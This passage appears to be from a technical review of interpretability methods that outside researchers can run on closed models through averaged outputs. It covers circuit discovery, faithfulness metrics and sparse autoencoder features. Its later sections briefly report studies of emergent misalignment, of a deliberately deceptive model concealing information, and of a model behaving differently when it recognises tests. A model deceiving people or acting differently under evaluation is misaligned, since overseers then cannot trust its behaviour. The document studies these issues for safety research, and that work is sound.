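| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard error | 0.017 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.55 | 0 |
| Mean absolute effect | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Share of positive effects | 50% | 100% |
| 10th percentile | −0.5 | 0.05 |
| 90th percentile | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The standard error gives little warning, because it measures only how precisely the job has estimated the mean. The mean absolute effect shows that the head matters, but it also rises when effects vary randomly around zero. Control patches help separate the two cases. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares its patches with patches to randomly chosen heads, and with patches using activations from prompts that follow the same rule in different words. The averages from these controls can also leave the provider's machines.

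Two groups of opposite effects can have the same standard deviation as one wide spread of effects. Percentiles or a histogram can show the difference, but they take up more of the output limit. Returning the mean, the standard deviation, the share of positive effects and two percentiles for every cell of an 80-layer grid would take 4,000 numbers. Testing every fourth layer would reduce this to 1,000, the moderate rule's cap.

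Published averages near zero can be hard to interpret even with standard deviations. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports mean effects of about zero across all depths of LLaMA-2 13B. The paper says the processing may be spread over many layers or may happen somewhere single-layer patches can't detect, and that other interventions would be needed to tell which.

Recent work gives good reason to expect that prompts for the same task will fall into groups that a model processes differently. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced how three small models handled individual prompts in the two-person task. GPT-2's processing depended strongly on the order of the names, while Pythia's depended more on small changes in wording. Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2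 small, with almost no overlap between the connections that mattered most in each. Both results show that averaging over templates can mix different mechanisms, though neither demonstrates a perfect cancellation like the one above. This mixing can also affect the circuits that researchers assemble from the averaged effects.

The obvious remedy is to request a separate average for each template. The code can also group the prompts by how the model processes them and return a count of the prompts from each template in each group. These counts could leave the provider's machines if the groups were large enough. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups examples in this way. In its test on GPT-2 with a mix of examples from several tasks, each group contained examples from only one task.

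If the groups don't match any label the researcher supplied, the results show two groups of about 500 pairs but not which prompts belong to each. Someone with the individual effects would sort the prompts by effect and read those at each end. They might notice that the negative effects all came from sentences with an unusual verb. An outside researcher has to think of that possibility and test it in another job. The code can try hundreds of text properties automatically, but it can't find a difference that none of them captures.

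Interchange intervention accuracy has the same limitation. With an accuracy of 0.90, the failures could be scattered or could all come from one kind of sentence. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses the result for each pair of inputs to look for sets of inputs on which an explanation holds completely. The provider could run this search and release the size of each set, but the list of inputs would have to stay on its machines.

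## Can a circuit be found and tested from dataset-level scores?

Averaged patching effects show which components matter for a task. To describe a circuit, a researcher must also find which components pass information to which others, and check that these connections are enough to perform the task. Programs can do most of this automatically by scoring every connection over a dataset, keeping the strongest, switching off the rest and measuring how well the model still performs the task. Nobody has to look at individual prompts while the program runs, so the procedure suits remote execution.

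### Scoring every connection

Circuit discovery programs treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge connects each node to every later node that can read what it adds to the residual stream. Even GPT-2 small, with 12 heads and one MLP in each of its 12 layers, has 32,491 edges under the usual convention that each head has three inputs. Patching every edge exactly on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take about 32 million runs of the model.

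*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an early program that patches edges one by one. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, replacing each edge's value with the one from a corrupted prompt. If the model's output probabilities barely change, ACDC deletes the edge. The paper reports that ACDC recovered most of the circuits researchers had already found by hand. The overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits it with recovering complete circuits, which is more than the original paper claims.

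Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from gradients, as attribution patching does for single components:

score(u → v) = (z_corrupted − z_clean) · g

Here z is the output of the sending component u, and g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the input of the receiving component v, calculated on the clean prompt. A negative score means corrupting the edge should lower the logit difference. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), scoring every edge takes a small, fixed number of forward and backward passes, however many edges the model has.

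The estimate fails where the output is locally flat. Suppose the output equals an activation a until a reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that. If a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the output by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) addressed this with EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients. It blends the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions and averages the gradients. With five blends, a would be 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, and the gradients would be 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the score is (0 − 3) × 0.4 = −1.2, much closer to the true effect of −1.

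The code then averages each edge's score over all the prompt pairs and keeps the edges with the largest absolute averages. Positive and negative scores can cancel out in these averages, just as they can in averages for single components.

Researchers usually keep the full list of scores when they work on their own machines. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, saves the results of its thirteen discovery algorithms in a common score file, so a researcher can try a different cut-off later. For a closed model, the file may be too big to release. If the 80-layer example model had 64 heads in each layer, it would have about 39.7 million edges, and only the loose output rule would allow that many scores to be released. Under the moderate rule, the code has to choose the edges during the job and return, say, the top 300 with their mean scores. The researcher must then either fix the cut-offs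 in advance or ask the provider to keep the file for later jobs.

### Testing the edges that remain

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) sets out three tests for a circuit. All three use F, the average logit difference over a set of prompts. To calculate F for a circuit C, the code replaces every component outside C with its average activation. M is the whole model, and K is a set of components that the code also removes.

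| Test | What the code calculates | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The gap between F(M) and F(C) | Close to 0 |
| Completeness | The gap between F(M without K) and F(C without K), for many choices of K | Close to 0 for every K |
| Minimality | The change in F(C without K) when the code also removes one component | Clearly above 0 for every component, with a suitable K |

Completeness matters because models often have redundant components. If two separate circuits can each do the task, either one is faithful by itself. When a proposed circuit includes only one of them, removing that one from both the model and the proposed circuit shows the omission, because the model still works but the proposed circuit doesn't.

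Every entry in the table comes from averages over the dataset, so the results can leave the provider's machines. Choosing K is difficult because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. Wang and colleagues sampled sets at random, removed whole groups of similar heads, and ran a search that built up the most damaging set one component at a time. All three methods can run inside a job, although removing groups requires the researcher to know which heads belong together.

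Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, wanted to compare discovery methods without the comparison depending on one cut-off. They define faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] ÷ [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 3, the ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.5, faithfulness is 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and plots the results as a curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best.

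As a simplified example with three circuit sizes, suppose faithfulness is 0 with no edges and 1 with either half or all of them. CPR is then 0.75 and CMD is 0.25. If the half-size circuit instead had a faithfulness of 1.2, because it left out components that work against the right answer, CPR would improve to 0.85 but CMD would worsen to 0.35. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) therefore suggests CPR for finding the components that help a model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour. Most safety research has an aim closer to the second.

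*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can give a method a poor score for correctly identifying components with negative effects, because including them lowers the circuit's faithfulness. A job can return both measures and the ten points on the curve, a total of only twelve numbers.

Mueller and colleagues' results are encouraging for gradient estimates. These are some of their CMD scores on the two-person task:

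| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Exact patching did badly on Qwen, possibly because it is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. EAP-IG had the best results overall. Later, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested a newer gradient method, RelP, on the benchmark's five tasks for Llama 3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and came second on the other two.

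The benchmark also keeps some of its test prompts private. Researchers upload a circuit and get back its score, so they already work without seeing the individual results behind it. But they can inspect the models, which are all open.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the two-person task had a faithfulness of 87 percent. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit with small changes to the method. They identified six choices a researcher must make, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace them with, and whether to treat token positions separately. Some combinations gave individual scores above 100 percent or below 0.

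Switching from nodes to edges raised the score substantially. With separate token positions, the median score for edges was well over 100 percent, even though this version best matches Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit. Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. The score also rose with the number of prompts in those averages, and it was higher when the names in the sentence were in one order than in the other.

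A faithfulness score from a remote job is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports all these choices. Since the choices are settings in the code, one job can run several versions of the test and return a score for each.

Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts. The circuit matched the model on average, but not on many individual prompts, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Some of this variation comes from dividing by small gaps, which also affects patching effects. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. An output check would probably block the worst case because it is a single prompt's score, but a researcher could request the 5th and 95th percentiles instead.

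The ablation method can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew how it worked. One edge carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit has to include that edge if ablation sets it to zero, which destroys the information, but can leave it out if ablation replaces its value with the identical one from another prompt. In an earlier test, the true circuit included the edge but the searches used values from other prompts, and the search programs appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, all three programs recovered it perfectly.

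### Would another dataset give the same circuit?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data change. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks. For each, they redrew the dataset 100 times with the bootstrap and searched for the circuit again, mostly with EAP-IG. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

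The average index was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of 300 edges each would share about 216 edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which would require about 267 shared edges.

They trace the problem to the scores. In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact effect typically varied between prompts by about half its mean, and EAP's estimates varied by more than their mean. This variation matters because the program has to rank thousands of edges, and small errors can push many of them across the cut-off. It would matter much less for measuring one edge, since with 1,000 independent pairs, a standard deviation equal to the mean gives a standard error of only about 3 percent of the mean.

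Circuits seemed more stable when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799) than when they used bootstrap samples. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they didn't paraphrase the subject-verb task, and a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third of them.

Settings mattered even more. For one task on the instruction-tuned Llama, changing how EAP-IG combined scores and which values it patched in produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges with a Jaccard index of 0.086, which works out to three shared edges. Yet the two circuits reproduced the model's answers almost equally well, disagreeing with it on 19 and 20 percent of prompts. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is the only possible explanation.

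Some of this instability may come from circuits that were too small. On the two-person task, the same model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that their index counts all edges equally, so the circuits could share a stable core even if less important edges vary.

An outside researcher can run the same check without seeing any individual scores. The code keeps each pair's edge scores on the provider's machines, redraws the pairs 100 times and selects a circuit from each redraw. It then returns the average Jaccard index and, for each edge in the main circuit, the share of redraws that included it. For a circuit of 300 edges, the mean scores and these shares come to 600 numbers, which is within the moderate rule's cap.

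### What pooling token positions loses

EAP normally adds up each edge's scores over all token positions, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that large positive and negative scores at different positions can cancel, leaving an edge with a total near zero. Adding up scores can also rank an edge with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position.

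They measured the effect of both problems on the two-person task in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges with and without each one. Cancellation changed 17.1 percent of the edges in the top 1 percent, compared with 3.9 percent when they used the same ranking method on different subsets of the data. Overestimating widespread small effects changed 17.5 percent, compared with 3.6 percent.

Their alternative scores each edge separately at each position. When prompts differ in length, it uses a schema that divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans. For example, "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both be labelled as the subject. Circuits found this way reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges.

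A researcher can label the spans before submitting a job. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the labeling schemas, and the results improved when they also gave it scores showing which tokens in each prompt had most influenced the model under study. Such per-example scores can't leave the provider's machines, so an outside researcher would have to do without them or have the provider run the schema-writing model inside the job. On one task, schemas written without the scores gave less faithful small circuits but more faithful large ones.

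### How Wang and colleagues found their circuit

Wang and colleagues worked mostly by hand, so their study shows which steps involved people looking at attention patterns and for which steps averages were enough. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should fill in "Mary". The researchers found 26 attention heads that together identify the names, rule out the one that appears twice and copy the other.

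Their main method was path patching, which changes what one head sends to chosen later components without changing its other connections. They started at the output and worked backward.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Patch each head's direct path to the output | Average change in logit difference |
| See which tokens the strongest heads attend to | Attention patterns, summarised as an average of 0.59 on the correct name |
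| Check that these "name mover" heads copy names | Success rate over 1,000 samples, above 95% for all three heads |
| Find four heads that stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name | Average patching effects and average attention |
| Work out whether those four heads pass on the name or its position | Average effects on specially altered sentences |
| Find four earlier heads that feed them | Average patching effects |
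| Sort the earlier heads into two pairs | Attention patterns |
| Find two more heads that one of the pairs depends on | Average patching effects |
| Remove the name movers and look for backups | Average patching effects |
| Describe what each of the eight backups does | Each head's behaviour before the removal, including what it attended to |
| Test the whole circuit | Averages |

Wang and colleagues identified nearly all the heads from averages, and used attention patterns mainly to work out what the heads did. Haklay and colleagues point out that inspecting attention patterns is slow and open to bias, and that strong attention doesn't prove that one component affects another. The patterns are therefore the weaker evidence in the study, but they gave Wang and colleagues ideas to test.

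Code can replace some of the inspection by averaging attention between token roles. The task has five important roles: the correct name, the first and second mentions of the other name, the token after the first mention, and the end of the sentence. A five-by-five table for each of the 26 heads would take 650 numbers. But the researcher has to choose the roles in advance. One pair of heads attended from the second mention of the other name to the token after the first mention. A researcher who hadn't included that token would see only that these heads didn't attend to any of the names.

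For the copying test, the provider also has to let the code use the model's weights, because the test multiplies activations by a head's own weight matrices.

The final tests gave mixed results. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so it recovered 87 percent of the model's score. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups of heads, from both left their scores about equal. But a search for the set whose removal would produce the largest gap found one with a gap of 3.09, so the circuit was missing something important. Every head passed the minimality test, although some contributed as little as 1 percent of the original logit difference.

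Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would make a mistake. The circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the correct name too. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Repeating the wrong name once more had no such effect. Anyone can run this kind of check through a closed model's ordinary interface. It supports the circuit only modestly because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

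### Component names and secrecy

An edge list can reveal a model's minimum size even if it includes only a few components. Wang and colleagues name heads by layer and position, counting from zero. Their list includes head 11.10, so the model must have at least 12 layers and at least 11 heads in each. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

If the provider replaces the component names with random codes, the list still shows how many components are in the circuit and how they connect. Rough depths, such as "in the last third of the model", are often enough for a general claim about where a step happens, but an exact fraction such as 9/11 suggests the number of layers. Circuit sizes can also leak information. If a job reports that a circuit has 325 edges and that this is 1 percent of the total, the reader can work out that the model has about 32,500 edges.

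Hiding the heads' names makes it much harder for others to check the work. Miller and colleagues could retest the circuit in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had named the heads in it. With random codes, a second team couldn't tell whether it had found the same heads unless the provider used the same codes for every job, or compared the two circuits itself and released their Jaccard index. The second option reveals less, but both teams would have to trust the provider's comparison.

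### Dataset-level weights between sparse features

Heads and MLPs often have several functions at once, so some researchers build circuits from sparse features instead. Researchers at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's closed models, using a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

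The direct connection between two features has a strength, called a virtual weight, that is the same for every prompt. It is the dot product of the vector that the target feature uses to read and the sum of the vectors that the source feature writes before the target's layer. But because millions of features share the residual stream, many pairs have large virtual weights by accident, even if the two features never fire together. The researchers call this interference.

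Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) reduces it by using data on when the features fire:

TWERA(i → j) = V_ij × mean(a_i × a_j) ÷ mean(a_j)

Here V_ij is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, a_i and a_j are their activations, and the means are over all tokens in a dataset.

For example, two source features might both have a virtual weight of 2 to the same target. The target fires on 10 of 1,000 tokens, with a strength of 1 each time. The first source fires on 8 of those 10 tokens with a strength of 0.5, so mean(a_i × a_j) is 0.004, mean(a_j) is 0.01, and TWERA is 2 × 0.004 / 0.01 = 0.8. The second source fires only on tokens where the target doesn't, so its TWERA is 0. When the researchers sorted the connections of a feature for naming games by TWERA instead of virtual weight, many more of them made sense.

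The averaging can also remove real connections. If one feature prevents another from firing, the two rarely fire together, so their TWERA is close to zero however strong the effect is. A tiny virtual weight, meanwhile, can get a high TWERA if the two features often fire together. The measure also covers only direct connections through the residual stream, not those that pass through attention heads.

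A TWERA is a single number calculated over many tokens, but it may depend on very few of them, because only tokens on which both features fire add to its numerator. A provider should therefore count the distinct prompts on which both fire. It should also be careful about releasing the two means separately, since anyone who has them and the TWERA can work out the virtual weight. The code also has to select which connections to return. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, which makes about 450 trillion pairs. Limiting the analysis to one subject helps. In a smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features were active on enough two-digit addition problems to include, which still makes up to 4.3 million pairs. Most of the connections between these features were interpretable.

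The researchers used these weights alongside attribution graphs, which trace how features interact on a single prompt. A dataset-level weight shows that one feature tends to support another, but not which features combined to produce a particular answer. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path estimating the size of the sum and another computing its last digit. Attention also moves information between different tokens in different prompts, which no fixed weight can capture. The original graphs took attention patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended them to explain those patterns through interactions between features.

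## What do frequencies and scores tell about sparse features?

A weight between two sparse features is hard to use if nobody knows what either feature represents. Counts and averages can show how rare a feature is, whether it fires more on one kind of text than another, and whether the model's predictions depend on it. But they help little in working out what the feature represents, and all three output rules block the lists of top examples that researchers normally use for that.

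### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder contains one detector per feature, which works like a linear probe and gives the feature's strength on a token. The decoder contains one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to approximate the original activation:

zⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · x + bⱼ)

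x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, zⱼ is the strength of feature j, eⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and constant of its detector, dⱼ is its direction, c is a constant vector and x̂ is the approximation. A feature fires on a token if its strength is above zero. If only two features fire, with strengths 2 and 0.5 and directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and c is zero, then x̂ is (2, 0.5).

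Training brings x̂ close to x while allowing only a few features to fire. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. They trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. A provider is unlikely to give outsiders that much computing time, so they will mostly have to use a dictionary the provider already trained.

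Take a dictionary of 65,536 features for a layer of width 8,192. The moderate output rule would keep it on the provider's machines, because even one feature's direction has 8,192 entries. The usual aggregates, for m features and N tokens, are:

| Aggregate | Calculation | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | Tokens on which the feature fires ÷ N | How common the feature is in this text |
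| Share of dead features | Features that never fire ÷ m | How much of the dictionary this text leaves unused |
| Average number active (L0) | Firings of all features ÷ N | How sparse the dictionary is |
| Reconstruction error | Mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖² | How much of the activations the dictionary misses |
| Loss recovered | (L_zero − L_SAE) ÷ (L_zero − L_model) | How well the model predicts text from the approximation |
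| Co-firing count | Tokens on which two features both fire | Whether the features tend to occur together |
| Removal effect | L_SAE without the feature − L_SAE | Whether predictions depend on the feature |

x̄ is the average activation. L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, averaged over the text. The code measures it with the original activations (L_model), with the approximations (L_SAE) and with zeros in their place (L_zero).

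A frequency for every feature would take 65,536 numbers, which only the loose rule allows. Under the moderate rule, a researcher could get a histogram of the frequencies, or the frequencies of up to 1,000 chosen features.

### Scores that make a dictionary look better than it is

The share of dead features depends on the text as well as the dictionary. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the open model Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. On average, 15 percent of the features in a layer never fired. The figure was 5 percent with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, and 1 percent with 256-token passages from a text collection closer to the training data. A high share of dead features in a remote job may therefore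 mean only that the researcher sent the wrong kind of text.

Reconstruction error can also be low for a dictionary that misses much of the activation's structure. In many models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values on certain tokens, so nearly all of the variance lies along one direction, and a dictionary can score very well by reproducing that direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96 percent of the variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. The code can also calculate the error with that direction removed and return it as one more number.

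Loss recovered is high partly because it is measured against a very poor baseline, the model's loss when its activations are replaced with zeros. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the approximation and 12.0 with zeros, the score is (12.0 − 2.2) ÷ (12.0 − 2.0) = 98 percent, even though a rise of 0.2 can be a serious drop in ability. Gao and colleagues report a score of 98.2 percent for the GPT-4 dictionary, yet with the approximations in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. A researcher should ask for the three losses separately.

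Removal effects can pick out the wrong features. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on the same data from different random starting points and ranked the features by removal effect. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Each run had split the dominant direction among a different set of features, and removing one of them upset the balance between the rest. The Gemma models, where the direction was less dominant, didn't have this problem. In the affected models, excluding features partly aligned with that direction from the ranking largely solved it. A remote job can apply this fix using the provider's existing dictionary.

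Co-firing counts need an adjustment for how common each feature is. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = ln[p(i, j) ÷ (p(i) × p(j))] ÷ −ln p(i, j)

Here p(i) and p(j) are the shares of documents in which each feature fires, and p(i, j) is the share in which both do. NPMI is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If two features each fire in 20 of 1,000 documents, and both fire in 15, NPMI is ln(37.5) ÷ 4.20 ≈ 0.86. Jiang and colleagues tested the method by adding ten generated texts with unusual correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones, and the method detected the planted correlations. But they needed the features' names to filter out obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

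### Comparing two datasets or two versions of a model

Frequencies are most useful for comparisons. Suppose a feature fires 120 times on 10 million tokens of safety tests and 80 times on 10 million tokens of ordinary requests. If firings are independent and rare, the standard test is

z = (120 − 80) ÷ √(120 + 80) ≈ 2.8

For a single feature chosen in advance, this would be good evidence of a difference, since chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 0.5 percent of the time. But if the code tests all 65,536 features, about 300 of them should reach this level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5 percent error rate by the number of tests, which raises the required z to about 4.95. With 200 firings in total, the split would have to be at least 135 to 65. More text would make the same difference in rates easier to detect. With 100 million tokens from each source,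 there would be 1,200 firings against 800, giving a z of 8.9.

Firings often aren't independent, because a feature that fires once in a document is likely to fire there again. If they came in groups of five, the comparison would really be between 24 groups and 16, and z would drop to 1.3. It is safer to count the documents in which a feature fires, as Jiang and colleagues do.

Remote access is unnecessary for comparing the texts that models produce. One study ran answers from Grok-4 and nine other models through Llama 3.3 70B and counted which of Llama's features fired. It found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than the others. Anyone can do this with an open model, because the analysis describes the texts and not the model that wrote them. A remote job is worthwhile when the question concerns the closed model's own processing, such as whether it treats a safety test differently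 from an ordinary request.

The result can depend on which tokens are counted. The forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compared the features that fired when a deliberately deceptive open model concealed something with those that fired when it confessed. Forty-three features differed significantly after Bonferroni correction when averaged over the model's replies alone, but the difference disappeared when the average covered whole conversations. An outside researcher should therefore request separate counts for prompts and replies.

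The code compares two versions of a model by running both on the same prompts. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice and measured how much each of 2.1 million features changed in average strength on 44 prompts. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases, steered the model with each, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled its misalignment.

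An outside researcher could get this far with averages and rates alone, but would know the ten features only by number. Wang and colleagues learned that one of them represented a "toxic persona" by looking at the documents on which it fired most strongly.

A short list of features can capture much of what changed in fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that only 7 to 27 percent of features shifted at all after fine-tuning, and that a small fraction of features accounted for most of the total shift.

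The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* makes a similar comparison between training stages of a closed Anthropic model. It lists four features that became more active on misalignment tests as training went on, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". The team suppressed these four and ten other directions that seemed related to recognising tests, one at a time. On 100 artificial scenarios, the model normally took no misaligned actions, but suppressing some of the directions raised the rate to as much as 8 or 9 percent. Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions, so the increase wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. All of these rates could leave the provider's machines. Choosing the directions would be harder to do remotely, because the team found some of them by inspecting cases in which the model had mentioned being tested.

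Comparing a feature across model versions requires identifying the same feature in each. A dictionary trained on one version may fit the next one badly, and a newly trained dictionary will have its features in a different order. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tune the original dictionary instead of training a new one. If the provider has two separate dictionaries, the code has to match their features by direction, by when they fire or by their effects. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that these criteria can disagree, and that one overall similarity score doesn't show which features differ.

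### Why researchers want the top examples

Suppose a feature fires 20 times as often in legal documents as elsewhere. It might represent contracts, Latin phrases or numbered clauses, and we can't tell which from the frequency alone. A researcher would normally find out by reading the 20 passages where it fires most strongly.

The ranking of those passages is a per-example result, even if the researcher wrote all of them. Releasing only item identifiers, such as "passages 18, 204 and 977", would withhold the exact strengths and keep the text hidden from the provider's staff, but the researcher could look up the passages and learn nearly as much about the feature. A provider might reasonably allow this for a few features, since 20 identifiers reveal very little about the model's weights. It should still treat this as an exception, because lists for all 65,536 features would reveal much of what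 the dictionary contains.

Without the list, the researcher can guess a meaning and test it. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fit the guess, and recall is the share of fitting cases on which the feature fires. If 10,000 of 100,000 passages are legal, and the feature fires on 200 passages of which 180 are legal, precision is 0.90 and recall is 0.018. The feature fires mostly on legal text, but only on a small part of it, so the researcher could use the next job to test contracts and court judgments separately.

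This only works if someone thinks of the right concept. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) makes the same objection to methods that start from a concept and search for matching features. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson) reports that researchers at Anthropic typically start instead from a transcript with worrying behaviour and then identify the important features active in it. An outsider could compare a large group of worrying transcripts with a group of ordinary ones, but couldn't look up the features of a single transcript.

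### Automatic naming

A language model can read the examples inside the provider's system, so nobody outside needs to see them. In Paulo and colleagues' version, Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 short passages on which a feature fires, with the relevant words marked, and writes a one-sentence explanation. A second model then uses the explanation to predict which new passages make the feature fire. In their main tests, each feature's score was an aggregate over 100 passages on which it fired and 100 on which it didn't.

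The explanations went through two main tests. In detection, a scorer uses the explanation to judge whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked words are the ones the feature fires on. Median accuracy was about 0.74 to 0.76 on both, compared with 0.51 for explanations assigned at random. Features from an untrained autoencoder scored about 0.55, which is good evidence that the scores measure something the dictionary has learned. But a quarter of the trained features scored 0.63 or less on detection.

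The explanation is a sentence, so the numerical limits don't cover it, and the provider has to decide whether to release it. It summarises 40 passages, which makes it safer than a description of one activation, but it might quote one of them. A more cautious provider could have the model choose from a list of labels that the researcher supplies, and return the label's number and score. *SAEVerbalizer* instead produces an explanation from the feature's decoder direction, without reading any examples.

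A feature's name depends on which passages the naming model reads. Paulo and colleagues found that a name based only on the top passages is often too narrow. For one feature, the top passages suggested buffers, things that separate or protect. A wider sample also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample led to a vague name about grammar, while the top passages led to a correct one about food. The code can try both samples and keep the name with the better score.

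Names can also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. The neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions seemed just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 82 percent of the sets of top sentences for random directions, compared with 80 percent for neurons and 14 percent for randomly chosen sentences.

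The problem may be milder for sparse features, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but trusting a name based on one dataset is still risky. The job can generate the name from one dataset and score it on another, which adds only one number to the output.

Scores for individual features are unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring with different texts, random samples and naming models. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. These scores are AUROC values, so they aren't directly comparable with Paulo and colleagues' accuracies. But when they drew a new sample from the same text, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance.

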